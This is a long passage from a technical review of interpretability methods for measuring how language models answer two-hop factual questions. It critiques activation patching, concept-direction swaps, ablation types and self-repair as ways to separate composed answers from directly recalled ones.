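| Donor's own answer | praktisch | +0.24 |

The figures don't support dividing 0.20 by 0.95 to credit the compositional route with 21% of the effect or of the prompts. They can't be probabilities, because the two falls add up to more than 1. They could be reciprocal ranks, but then a rise of 0.20 could mean that "práctico" came fifth on every item, or that it came first on a fifth of the items and far down the ranking on the rest.

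A vector from another prompt, and possibly from another layer, could wreck the original answer whichever route had produced it, so the fall of 0.95 isn't an estimate of the compositional route's contribution either. The rise in the counterfactual answer is better evidence, because it shows that something specific to the donor's word combined with the recipient's target language. That is hard to explain unless the model was using the antonym, and Khandelwal and Pavlick draw the same conclusion.

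The donor's own answer rose slightly more in score than the counterfactual answer. This suggests that the vector contained either the German answer or a representation of the instruction to translate into German. If both prompts had asked for Spanish, the two answers would have been the same word, and the evidence for composition would have looked stronger than it was. The problem is clearer in one arithmetic pair, where the patch mainly lowered the original answer's score and raised the donor's, so the inserted state may have held only the finished number.

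The patch had smaller effects on the tasks that go from a product to its company and then to the company's headquarters or chief executive than on the antonym tasks. On these product tasks, the effects were larger for items with a compositional signature than for those with a direct one, as expected if the signature tracks a real difference in route. This supports ranking items by how much they depend on the intermediate result. But the patch could have missed a compositional route in items with a direct signature, because the insertion point was chosen using items where the intermediate result was easy to read and may be wrong for the others.

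### Patches that repair wrong answers

Some earlier experiments moved hidden states to correct a model's mistakes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues generated 1,104 two-step questions for Vicuna 13B, but only 46 were usable because the model had to answer each step correctly when asked separately. One was about the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script. They had the model process "the company that created Visual Basic Script" while blocking its attention to "the current CEO of", then inserted the resulting hidden state at the end of the CEO prompt. Blocking attention is another way to keep the answer out of the donor state, since the model computes the state for Microsoft without access to the rest of the question.

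Accuracy was 19.57% (9 of 46 questions) without help, 35.71% when the prompt told the model to think step by step, and 50% (23 of 46) with the patch. The 35.71% is presumably out of a different number of questions, since no whole number out of 46 gives it. A patched question counted as correct if any combination of source layer and target layer produced the right answer. A 40-layer model has 1,600 such combinations, whereas the unpatched model had one attempt. The 50% is therefore the fraction of questions for which at least one combination works, and a researcher couldn't have known in advance which one.

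Biran and colleagues proposed a variant called back-patching, which needs only one prompt. They record the hidden state at a late layer, run the same prompt again, and insert the state at the same token in an earlier layer. They reasoned that a model may identify John Lennon only in layers after those that store facts about his marriage. Back-patching lets those earlier layers process the bridge entity. It produced the right answer for 32–66% of the questions that the models had got wrong despite knowing both facts.

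Here, too, a question counted as a success if patching between any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs with the source later than the target. It would help to know how often the same number of patches with unrelated vectors would produce the right answer. In the Llama models, back-patching worked more often at the final token than at the end of the description (47% against 39% in Llama 3 8B), so the model may often fail after it has identified the bridge entity.

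The result fits the view that some failures are due to timing, but it can't show how much of an answer comes from composition and how much from direct recall. The donor and recipient are the same question, so there is no counterfactual answer to look for, and the extra processing might also help direct recall. The repaired questions are ones the model originally got wrong, so they reveal little about how it reached its correct answers. Biran and colleagues expect that other pathways exist besides the one they studied.

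### When a swap fails

Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, report an almost complete failure. The model they tested, Qwen3.5-9B, can process images, but this test used only text. In one pair, the recipient prompt starts with a value of 10, sets it to 2 and then adds 3, giving 5. The donor starts with 10, adds 2 and then removes 1, giving 11. If the donor's intermediate value of 12 replaced the recipient's 2, the answer should be 12 + 3 = 15. Because the second steps differ, copying the donor's answer would give 11 instead.

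The experiment covered 16 pairs at eight layers and three token positions, 384 patches in all. None produced the counterfactual answer, although 13 changed the answer to something else. Reinserting a run's own state never changed the answer in 128 trials, and inserting a random donor's state changed it once in 112. The 13 changes suggest that the patched states had a small influence but didn't shift answers to the predicted value. The model answered correctly 87.5% of the time both with the patches and in the control that reinserted a run's own state.

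Such a null result has at least three possible explanations. One is that the patch was in the wrong place. Zhang and Lu replaced one token's state at a time, and the recipient prompt still contained the words that set the value to 2. Later positions could attend to those words again, or the model may have done the arithmetic at a position or layer that the test didn't cover. For a factual question, the reading window in Qwen2.5-7B shows that substituting the same entity can work at layer 8 and fail at a much later layer.

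The vector may also have been in the wrong format. A model can represent an entity one way after inferring it and another way when looking up a fact about it. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) trained small transformers on invented facts and inserted the result of the first hop where the second hop normally takes the bridge entity's name. On combinations outside the training distribution, this never produced the right answer. Nothing in the training had taught the models that an entity they output is the same as that entity given as input. Adding training examples that map each entity to itself recovered two-hop reasoning.

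The third explanation, that the model has no compositional route for the question, is convincing only after the researcher has tested the other two. The researcher can test the format by inserting the same vector into a one-hop prompt, "the capital of X is", and checking whether the model outputs "Sacramento". They can test the place by checking whether a swap at that position and layer works on other questions in the same model. If both tests succeed and the swap still leaves "Austin" unchanged, direct recall is a good explanation, though a copy of Texas that the swap did not replace could also keep the answer the same.

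The 384 patches reuse the same 16 pairs, so they are not 384 independent tests. At any one layer and position, 0 successes out of 16 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%, even if the pairs are independent. Zhang and Lu limit their conclusion to the single-token replacement they tested.

### The effect of a whole vector

Even a successful swap measures the indirect effect of everything in the vector, so it can overstate the bridge entity's importance. One control is to use a donor that reaches the same bridge entity by another path, so that any change must come from the rest of the vector. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) found that whole-state swaps of this kind preserved the original answer in 98–99.5% of cases in a looped transformer (one that runs the same layers several times) trained on ten-hop chains. It's unclear how far this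 result applies to ordinary models and real facts.

Copies of the bridge entity at other positions have the opposite effect, making the swap understate the model's use of the compositional route. Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity at the final token in 34–75% of correctly answered questions, depending on the model. If the representation of Texas has already been copied to the final token, patching at "Dallas" doesn't change that copy, and the model can still use it to reach Austin.

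The two errors can offset each other. In the four-cell example, a perfect swap of Texas for California lowers Austin's lead by 7 of the 12 points. If stray information about Oakland lowered it by 2 more, and a surviving copy of Texas kept it 3 points higher, the measured fall would be 6 points, or 50% instead of 58%. The two percentages are close only because the errors nearly cancel. Since nobody knows which error is larger in a given model, the measured figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the bridge's share.

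Correcting one error can also make the other worse. A researcher could patch the final token as well to remove the copy of Texas, but that token is the most likely to contain the donor's question and answer. Replacing only the part of the vector that represents Texas would avoid this, if the researcher can identify it.

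## Replacing only the features or directions that stand for the bridge entity

A more selective swap changes "Texas" to "California" inside the hidden state and leaves the rest of the vector alone. It relies on the idea that a hidden state is roughly a sum of directions, each standing for a concept and each present to some degree. A researcher who knows the directions for Texas and California can make the edit

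h′ = h − a·v(Texas) + b·v(California),

where h is the hidden state, v(Texas) and v(California) are the two directions, and a and b set how much to remove and how much to add. Anything that h holds about Dallas, the word "capital" or the grammar of the sentence stays in place, as long as it lies along other directions. This deals with the main weakness of the whole-state swap, which brings in stray information about Oakland. But the researcher now has to find the right directions and choose a and b, and both choices affect how much of the answer the bridge entity seems to account for.

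### Features from an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to stand in for the MLP layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, to find the parts to swap. It has 30 million features, units that are inactive most of the time and often respond to a single recognisable concept. Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model whose steps are easier to follow than the original's. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph whose nodes are active features and whose edges represent the influence of one feature on another. They then pruned the weak nodes and edges and grouped related features by hand.

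In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. Together, the "Texas" features and this group promote "Austin". The graph also has positive connections directly from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, which is why the researchers say that two-step reasoning coexists with shortcut reasoning on this prompt. They don't consider this unusual, since almost every prompt they examined had several mechanisms working in parallel.

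A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. For the swap, the researchers made a second graph for the Oakland prompt, which had "California" features where the first had "Texas" features. They then ran the Dallas prompt while inhibiting the Texas group and activating the California group, and the model answered "Sacramento".

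Lindsey and colleagues repeated the swap with other places. Some swaps needed a larger injection before the answer changed, and in those cases the new features did not stand for a US state. The researchers suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the circuit that was active in the original prompt.

The Sacramento result is good evidence that the real model's second hop uses these features. It is weaker evidence about how common this is. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs and estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. The change in answer also doesn't measure how much each route contributes, since the shortcut from Dallas to Austin was presumably still active during the swap.

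### Reading shares off the graph

With attention held fixed, influences along different paths in the graph can be added together, so the shares can be calculated from the graph by comparing the total influence of paths to "Austin" that pass through "Texas" with the total for paths that do not. The result would describe the replacement model on one prompt, and it might not match the real model for several reasons.

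The first is that the graph takes the attention patterns from the original run as given, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why attention moved it. If the presence of Texas helps the final token attend to the right part of the sentence, that effect is part of the compositional route, but no edge represents it.

The replacement model also doesn't reproduce the original exactly. Lindsey and colleagues make up the difference with error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the compositional route through Texas contributes 4 points to Austin's score, the direct route from Dallas contributes 1 and error nodes contribute 3. The compositional route then accounts for 80% of the points that the graph explains. Its share of the whole score would be 50% if all of the error belonged to the direct route, and 88% if all of it belonged to the compositional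 route. The share could also fall outside that range, because the 3 points may be the sum of larger positive and negative contributions.

A chain of edges in the graph may also have no counterpart in the real model, which Lindsey and colleagues call mechanistic unfaithfulness. Their interventions only partly guard against this, because they hold activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the change in the model's actual output as the most important check.

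Even in a perfect graph, the edges would describe what Texas contributes to Austin's score in the Dallas run, whereas the indirect effect compares Texas with California. The edge weights help find candidate routes and decide which features to swap, but measuring the size of each route's effect requires interventions in the original model.

### Directions from the Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, find directions without training a second network. Their Jacobian lens measures how a very small change to a hidden state in one layer would change the model's final hidden states, at the same token position and at later ones. A matrix of such rates of change is called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over a thousand passages of ordinary text:

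J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for all positions t′ ≥ t

Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J(l) gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The direction for "Texas" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "Texas" now or later. The averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to output "Texas" with the particular role "Texas" plays in that prompt.

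To swap two concepts, they measure how much of each direction the hidden state contains and exchange the two amounts. If these amounts are c(Texas) and c(California), the edit is

h′ = h + α·[c(Texas) − c(California)]·[v(California) − v(Texas)],

where α = 1 is an exact exchange. In one example, the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appears in the prompt.

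On 50 two-hop prompts, with replacements drawn at random from the same category, the swap put the predicted answer first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These percentages give the share of prompts on which the swap succeeded, so they don't measure how much the bridge contributed to each success.

The failures are equally hard to interpret, because swaps often fail even when there is no bridge to infer. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same kind of swap to prompts that name the entity outright, such as "the capital of France is", with four questions for each of four categories (countries, months, animals and number words). The answers to these prompts should depend on the named entity, but only 76 of 192 swaps (40%) put the predicted answer first. Swaps worked best where the original concept's direction was strongly present beforehand, as it was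 for countries, and worked poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model may handle small integers elsewhere, or may represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens. So the 30% of two-hop swaps that fail on Sonnet 4.5 do not show that the model recalls 30% of the answers directly.

A failed swap is more informative when the same edit works on a closely related task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced its representation of "Spanish" with "French" while it read the question. The edit changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when the question asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but the model still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Across eight passages, the lens detected "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks. The model evidently can use the passage's language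 without this representation, and a direct route from Dallas to Austin could likewise operate while "Texas" is plainly readable.

### Does the direction hold only the bridge?

The direction for "ant" might contain a little of "6", in which case a two-hop swap would insert the answer along with the bridge, as a whole-state swap can. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the answers' directions instead, at different depths. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer did. If the intermediate swap worked only by inserting the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. Inserted answers are therefore unlikely to explain the typical success, though they could still add to the size of the effect on some prompts.

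A second objection is that the lens finds directions for saying words, and the model may use other directions for working with concepts. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a separate representation of each bridge entity by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply it in different ways, then subtracting the average for all the entities. They split this representation into a part made from 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping that part alone changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the lens directions for the bridge at their original values, the rate fell to 6%.

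This is the best evidence so far that a small part of the hidden state carries most of the bridge's influence on the answer. It also suggests that replacing a whole hidden state changes much that the second hop doesn't need. But the replacement worked on only 61% of prompts, so the lens may miss part of what the second hop uses.

One known gap in the lens is that it has only one direction per token, while many names span several tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the example of "photo", which could be a trace of photoperiodism or of many other words. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats the lens as a linear approximation to everything the later layers do and analyses its bias. An approximate direction causes more trouble in an edit than in a readout, because subtracting the direction for Texas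 removes only part of the concept, and adding the replacement's direction also adds any error in it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely, and they attribute some of their failed swaps to concepts that don't match any single token.

The researchers also removed the ten most active lens directions at each token position, over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version, accuracy on the two-hop questions fell from near-perfect to near zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage was almost unaffected. Sonnet 4.5 also did much better on arithmetic word problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

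The score near zero shows that two-hop answers depend heavily on this family of representations, which includes the bridge entity. It is weaker evidence against a substantial direct route from Dallas to Austin. A model with such a route should have kept answering if only the bridge had been removed, but the ten directions could also include "capital" or "city", which a direct route might need too. Performance on trivia questions, summarising and translation also fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, which suggests that the removal damages more than two-step reasoning.

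### Adding the new concept and deleting the old one

A swap removes the old bridge entity and adds a new one. Deleting Texas tests whether the original answer depended on the route through the bridge entity, and adding California tests whether that route can produce a new answer.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, ran the halves separately and together. Their method, Concept Lens, finds directions for concepts that span several tokens. In one prompt, which describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the bridge is "black hole" and the answer is "event horizon". To get a direction for "black hole", they put the phrase in a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember it, then add an unrelated sentence about Paris. They average the hidden states over that sentence after subtracting what is common to all concepts.

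Pairing prompts that ask for the same relation but have different bridges gave 2,400 trials on each of five models. The full edit removes the old bridge's direction over the last 12 token positions and adds the new bridge's direction over the last few, at the strength measured in the new bridge's own unedited prompt. The directions were based on either the Jacobian lens or a variant called the R-lens. Across both lenses and all five models, the full edit brought the new answer into the model's ten most likely tokens in 27.6–60.9% of trials. In 15.7–59.4% of trials, it also pushed the original answer out of the top ten.

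The table gives the results for the Jacobian-lens version. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of trials with the new answer in the top ten, and the second is the percentage with the original answer still there.

| Model | Delete and add | Add only | Delete only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.5 / 17.2 | 39.6 / 38.7 | 4.0 / 33.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.0 / 11.8 | 40.9 / 26.2 | 3.9 / 31.8 |
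| Qwen3 14B | 48.6 / 16.2 | 42.8 / 38.6 | 4.5 / 30.0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27.6 / 31.8 | 20.1 / 48.7 | 4.8 / 43.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.2 / 3.8 | 58.0 / 8.3 | 5.4 / 41.7 |

Adding the new concept accounts for nearly all of the new answer's promotion. Deletion alone promotes it about as often as adding a random direction does (1.7–4.8%), as expected.

In Llama 3.3 70B, adding the new concept pushed the original answer out of the top ten more often than deleting the old concept did, even though the addition left the old concept in place. A strong enough push towards "Sacramento" can displace "Austin" whether the model composed that answer or recalled it directly. So if the original answer disappears during a full swap, that is poor evidence that the model had relied on the old bridge to produce it.

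Only the deletion gives direct evidence of how the model reached its original answer. After the deletion, that answer stayed in the top ten in 30–43% of trials, compared with 90–97% when Gong and colleagues added a random direction. This suggests that the original answer often depended on the deleted component. But the comparison is imperfect because the control adds a direction instead of deleting one. A better control would delete an unrelated concept that is just as strongly present in the same hidden state. The top-ten threshold also misses smaller changes.

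Gong and colleagues caution that a model may not represent the intermediate concept a prompt implies. Adding the concept may still work in those cases, as the swaps with a neutral donor suggest.

### How strong the edit should be

Concept swaps are hard to use for measuring shares mainly because a researcher can make California as prominent as they like by choosing a large enough b. If the model then says "Sacramento", this shows that the second hop can determine the answer when its input is unusually strong, but not how much it contributed at ordinary strength.

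A dose-response curve shows the difference. Strength 0 is the unedited Dallas run, and strength 1 sets Texas and California to the levels they have in an ordinary run on the Oakland prompt. Higher strengths continue in the same direction. The table shows Austin's lead over Sacramento in two invented models, each with a total effect of 12 points between the two questions.

| Strength of the edit | Mostly compositional model | Mostly direct model |
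|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | −8 | 2 |
| 4 | −22 | −2 |

The indirect effect is defined by setting the bridge to the value the other question would have produced, so it is the change between strength 0 and strength 1. It is 7 points in the first model (58% of the total effect) and 2 points in the second (17%). At strength 2 the first model's lead has fallen by 14 points, more than the total effect of changing the question. At strength 4 both models answer "Sacramento", so counting flips doesn't distinguish them.

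The invented curves are straight lines, but real ones probably bend. If a curve stayed flat up to strength 1 and then dropped sharply, the model would hardly be using the bridge at its normal level, despite the swap's large effect at higher strengths. The strength at which the answer flips is also informative, but it depends on both the size of the original lead and the route.

None of the three experiments uses a strength of exactly 1. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibit a feature, they set it to a negative multiple of its original value, which goes beyond removing it. Their swaps for places outside the United States use larger injections, even further from strength 1, so they provide the least evidence about ordinary use.

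An exact exchange with the Jacobian lens gives California the level that Texas had. This matches strength 1 only if the model represents California in the Oakland prompt about as strongly as it represents Texas in the Dallas prompt. Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the France experiment at α = 2, which raised successes from 76 to 101 of 192. In the Dallas example, if California was initially absent, doubling the edit would set California to twice Texas's original level and Texas to the negative of that level, a combination that no ordinary prompt is likely to produce.

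Gong and colleagues come closest to the definition, since they measure the new concept's strength in its own prompt and don't adjust it to get a better result. But they add the direction at several layers, and the residual stream keeps much of what was added at earlier layers, so the total may exceed the natural level.

Going above strength 1 can be reasonable. If a direction captures only half of what the second hop uses about California, inserting it at its natural level supplies only that half, and doubling it may correct the shortfall. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, represented each concept by a set of directions instead of one in models that process both images and text. The effects of their swaps generally grew as they enlarged the set, which is consistent with this explanation. A small effect at strength 1 may therefore reflect an incomplete direction, a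 weak route or both.

A researcher could separate these by calibrating the edit on a one-hop prompt. They would replace "Texas" with "California" in "the capital of Texas is" and record the change in logits, then restore "Texas" and find the strength at which the concept swap produces the same change. Using that strength on the Dallas question would correct for an incomplete direction without tuning the edit on the answer under study. This method assumes that the second hop uses an inferred Texas in the same way as a named one, which isn't always true, and that the error in the direction does no extra damage at the higher strength.

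Reporting the whole curve is better than reporting any one point because readers can see whether the effect is large at the natural level and whether the published success rate depends on going far beyond that level.

### When the model has several bridge entities in mind

A model may have more than one bridge entity to replace. In 2024, Shalev and colleagues described the possibility that the middle layers represent several candidate intermediate answers and process them in parallel. For example, "The capital of the state containing Portland" might activate both Oregon and Maine. Replacing Oregon with California could then lead the model to answer "Augusta", the capital of Maine. A test that accepts only "Sacramento" would record a failure, even though the model composed its answer both before and after the swap.

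The error is harder to notice when the candidate bridge entities share an answer. Suppose a model must name the currency used in Hercule Poirot's home country. Poirot is Belgian, but people often take him for French, and the model might represent both countries. If Belgium contributes 4 points to the euro's lead over the yen, France contributes 2 and a direct association contributes 1, a researcher who replaces only Belgium and assigns the rest to the direct route will credit direct recall with 3 of the 7 points (43%) instead of 1 (14%).

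Results from the Jacobian lens give some support to the idea that models keep several candidates active. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 lens directions are active at a typical position in the middle layers, although several of them may describe one concept. After the model had read the single word "shark" in a list, the lens showed "whale", "fish" and "submarine", none of which had appeared.

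Another of their experiments suggests that the competition between candidates may not last into later layers. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to its value for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. If inferred bridges behave the same way, a swap in later layers would usually have only one candidate to replace. But a blend of two names at one position is quite different from a description that fits two states, and candidates could persist at separate positions.

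Before making the swap, a researcher can check which entities of the same kind as the bridge are active in the Dallas run. If there are several, the edit should set all of them to their levels in the Oakland run. This still fits the definition of the indirect effect, with the bridge treated as a set of entities at different strengths. It also requires more directions, and each one adds its own error to the hidden state.

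## Removing the bridge entity and what the surviving answer shows

Removing Texas without adding California tests more directly than a swap whether the original answer depended on the bridge entity. It can still be wrong to attribute the answer to the direct route if the model keeps answering "Austin", or to attribute the loss to the compositional route if "Austin" becomes less likely. This is partly because different methods of removal remove different things from the model.

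### Ways to remove an activation

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of reference prompts.
- Resampling ablation sets it to the value it takes on another prompt. Researchers usually repeat this with several prompts, because the result varies with the prompt they draw.
- Projection removes a single direction from a hidden state: h′ = h − (h·u)u, where u is a vector of length 1 that points along the direction for "Texas".
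- Attention knockout leaves the hidden states alone but stops one token position from reading another, by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity.

Setting a neuron to 0 can harm the model even if the neuron carries no information about the question. If its activation is about 2.5 on every prompt, for example, later layers have adapted to that value during training. Mean ablation and resampling keep whatever the prompts have in common, so the choice of prompts determines what they remove. Averaging over questions about many US states removes the identity of the state but keeps the information that it is a US state. If the bridge entity is Texas, resampling from a question about Houston doesn't remove it, and resampling from one about Oakland swaps it for California.

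Projection is more selective, but it leaves any part of the Texas representation that lies along other directions. Attention knockout is the least selective of the five methods for this purpose, because stopping the final token from attending to the "Dallas" position blocks both the Texas representation and any information the direct route would have used from that position.

Zero ablation and resampling can give very different results for the same neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Ömer Tekin Yavuz gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten one-hop questions about capitals, each with two options such as Paris and Stockholm. He selected 12 MLP neurons that mattered most when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 cut the model's margin (the logit of the correct option minus that of the other) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But when he replaced the same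 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the margin changed by at most about 1%.

The neurons barely vary between questions, with a typical deviation from their own average of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. The model evidently depends on this nearly constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carries anything about Paris. The group still passed the usual checks, since its neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect, and zeroing the group cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions. A researcher who used only zero ablation and a random control could easily have mistaken these neurons for the model's knowledge of capitals.

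### When the answer survives

The inference from a surviving answer to the direct route has three premises:

1. The ablation removed the bridge entity at the place where the researcher applied it.
2. The model had no other copy of the bridge entity to use, and did not work it out again.
3. Later layers did not make up for the loss.

If all three conditions hold, the direct route produced the answer in the ablated run. It may still have been only a backup in the ordinary run, since either route may be enough on its own.

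The first premise fails if the direction for Texas is incomplete, as the lens directions in the previous section probably are. It also fails if only a handful of neurons are removed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. It is therefore unsurprising when an answer survives the loss of a few neurons, whether the model composed it or recalled it directly.

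The second premise could fail if there are copies at other positions or if the model looks up the bridge entity twice. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied one-hop facts such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue, using 2,000 prompts for each of two models. They searched for a minimal set of layers that the entity's representation must pass through for the model to answer "German", where minimal means that the model needs every layer in the set. At the skipped layers, they inserted the hidden states of another entity, such as Bill Gates.

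| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a second, different set of layers | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the main set | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Average length of the second set | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Layer where the main set ends, on average | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Layer where the second set ends, on average | 13.9 | 18.1 |

That Dallas is in Texas is a fact of this kind. If a researcher deletes Texas after layer 6 but leaves "Dallas" intact, deeper layers may retrieve Texas again, and the model may still compose "Austin". Hochman and colleagues don't know whether models use the deeper layers this way in an undisturbed run. But ablation disturbs the earlier layers, so the deeper ones can affect its result even if they only take over after a disturbance. Their search was also greedy, so it probably missed some alternatives.

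Deleting Texas at every later layer would deal with this better than deleting it at one. Hochman and colleagues let the main set of layers finish, then overwrote the entity's state from that point on, and the models failed on more than 99% of the facts. But that experiment replaced the whole entity, so doing the same on the Dallas question would also remove the direct route. Information may also have left the position before the overwriting starts. In about half of the main sets in Llama, and 64% in Qwen, at least one layer had to pass information to later tokens.

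### Self-repair

The third premise fails when later components compensate for the one the researcher removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using one-hop facts such as the sport Honus Wagner played. One measure of a layer's importance was its direct contribution, which is how much its output, multiplied by the unembedding matrix, adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The other was how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with values from 15 other prompts.

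For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, because ablating a layer also removes whatever later layers would have taken from its output. McGrath and colleagues then measured the later layers' contributions again during the ablated runs. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual. Many later MLP layers, which normally push the top answer down, pushed it down less.

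With the final rescaling held fixed, the compensation for an ablated layer k is

compensation = Σ (contribution of layer l after the ablation − its contribution before), for all l > k.

Suppose a layer contributes 3 points to the logit, and later layers contribute 2 points more than usual after a researcher removes the layer. The logit then falls by only 1 point, so a researcher who takes that fall as the layer's contribution underestimates it by a factor of three.

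There is no standard correction. McGrath and colleagues found that ablation still lowers the answer's logit on average, so the compensation is usually partial. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models in several families, using ordinary text instead of selected facts. They too found that later components did not fully restore the lost effect. But the amount restored varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed.

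Some of this compensation happens without a spare route. The model rescales its final hidden state, so if removing a component makes that vector 10% shorter, the rescaling raises every remaining contribution by about 11%. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) also found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other in ordinary runs in five of seven model families, and that a layer corrects more strongly when the layer before it has contributed more. Removing one layer's output should therefore weaken the next layer's correction too, and so harm the answer less than the removed contribution would suggest.

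In the Dallas question, a later layer might compensate for the removal of Texas by restoring it, or by strengthening the direct link from Dallas to Austin. The model still answers "Austin" either way, but it is composing the answer only if Texas was restored.

### When the answer becomes less likely

The opposite inference takes the fall in the answer's score as the compositional route's contribution. It needs the removal to be complete and uncompensated, as before, and it has two premises of its own:

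1. The ablation removed only the bridge entity, and nothing that the direct route uses.
2. The rest of the model could still work normally on the altered state.

General damage violates both. It lowers the score of an answer the model recalled directly, and the researcher then attributes the drop to composition.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, went further than most in trying to link such a fall to the bridge entity. They first sorted two-hop questions into two sets for each of eight models. A question went into the shortcut set if the model could still answer it with the subject or a relation masked, or if the model no longer answered correctly when the question was reworded with synonyms, which suggests a memorised phrase. A question went into the latent-reasoning set if it showed no shortcut and had a single answer, and if the model could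 recall both facts separately and name the bridge entity when asked to write out its steps.

For Llama 2 7B, this put 1,878 of 4,728 questions in the shortcut set, 328 in the latent-reasoning set, and more than half in neither. The shortcut label means only that the model can answer a question directly, with a relation masked. The model may still compose the answer when given the whole question.

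Attention knockout hardly distinguished the two sets. Yang, Sun and colleagues blocked the final token's attention to the subject (such as "Machu Picchu") over 7 layers at a time in the 7B model and 10 in the 13B model. The largest drop in the answer's probability was 40–50% in both sets, and it occurred at slightly earlier layers for shortcuts. Similar drops would be expected if both routes use information from the subject's position. A 40% drop in probability also doesn't mean that this information contributes 40% of the answer, because the size of any such share depends on the scale used to measure the output.

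For a more selective removal, they used the logit lens in reverse. They converted the hidden state at the subject into a score for every token, lowered the scores of tokens related to the bridge entity and slightly raised those of tokens related to the subject. Then they converted the scores back into a hidden state:

h′ = (modified logits) · W⁺,

where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the unembedding matrix, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. The edit made the correct answer clearly less probable, more so in the 7B model than in the 13B one. Yang, Sun and colleagues conclude that the bridge information at the subject is decisive for the answer.

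However, they report this edit only for the latent-reasoning set. Making the same edit on the shortcut set would help separate composition from direct recall. If the answer's probability fell by, say, 40% on latent-reasoning questions and 5% on shortcut questions, the edit would seem to be removing something that only composition needs. Falls of 40% and 35% would suggest general damage. The result for latent-reasoning questions alone is compatible with either explanation.

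The edit may also have suppressed the answer itself. The bridge-related tokens are those that appear in Wikipedia passages about the bridge entity but not in passages about the subject. For the Dallas question, the list would include "Austin" if the passages about Texas mention it and those about Dallas don't. Yang, Sun and colleagues say that changing the weight given to the answer made no significant difference, which is some reassurance, but they give no figures.

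### Classifying questions by what the hidden state contains

The same study proposes a way to classify questions without removing anything. The attribute rate of an entity, AR, is the proportion of the top 1,000 logit-lens tokens at the subject that appear in Wikipedia passages about that entity. The Attribute Rate Ratio compares the bridge entity b with the answer o:

ARR(b, o) = log(AR(b) / AR(o)).

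A positive value counts as latent reasoning, and zero or below counts as a shortcut. In Llama 2 7B, the bridge's rate was 58% on latent-reasoning questions and 5% on shortcut questions. The answer's rate was similar in both, at 38% and 35%. Across the eight models, the ratio agreed with the labels on 89–92% of shortcut questions and 86–89% of latent-reasoning questions.

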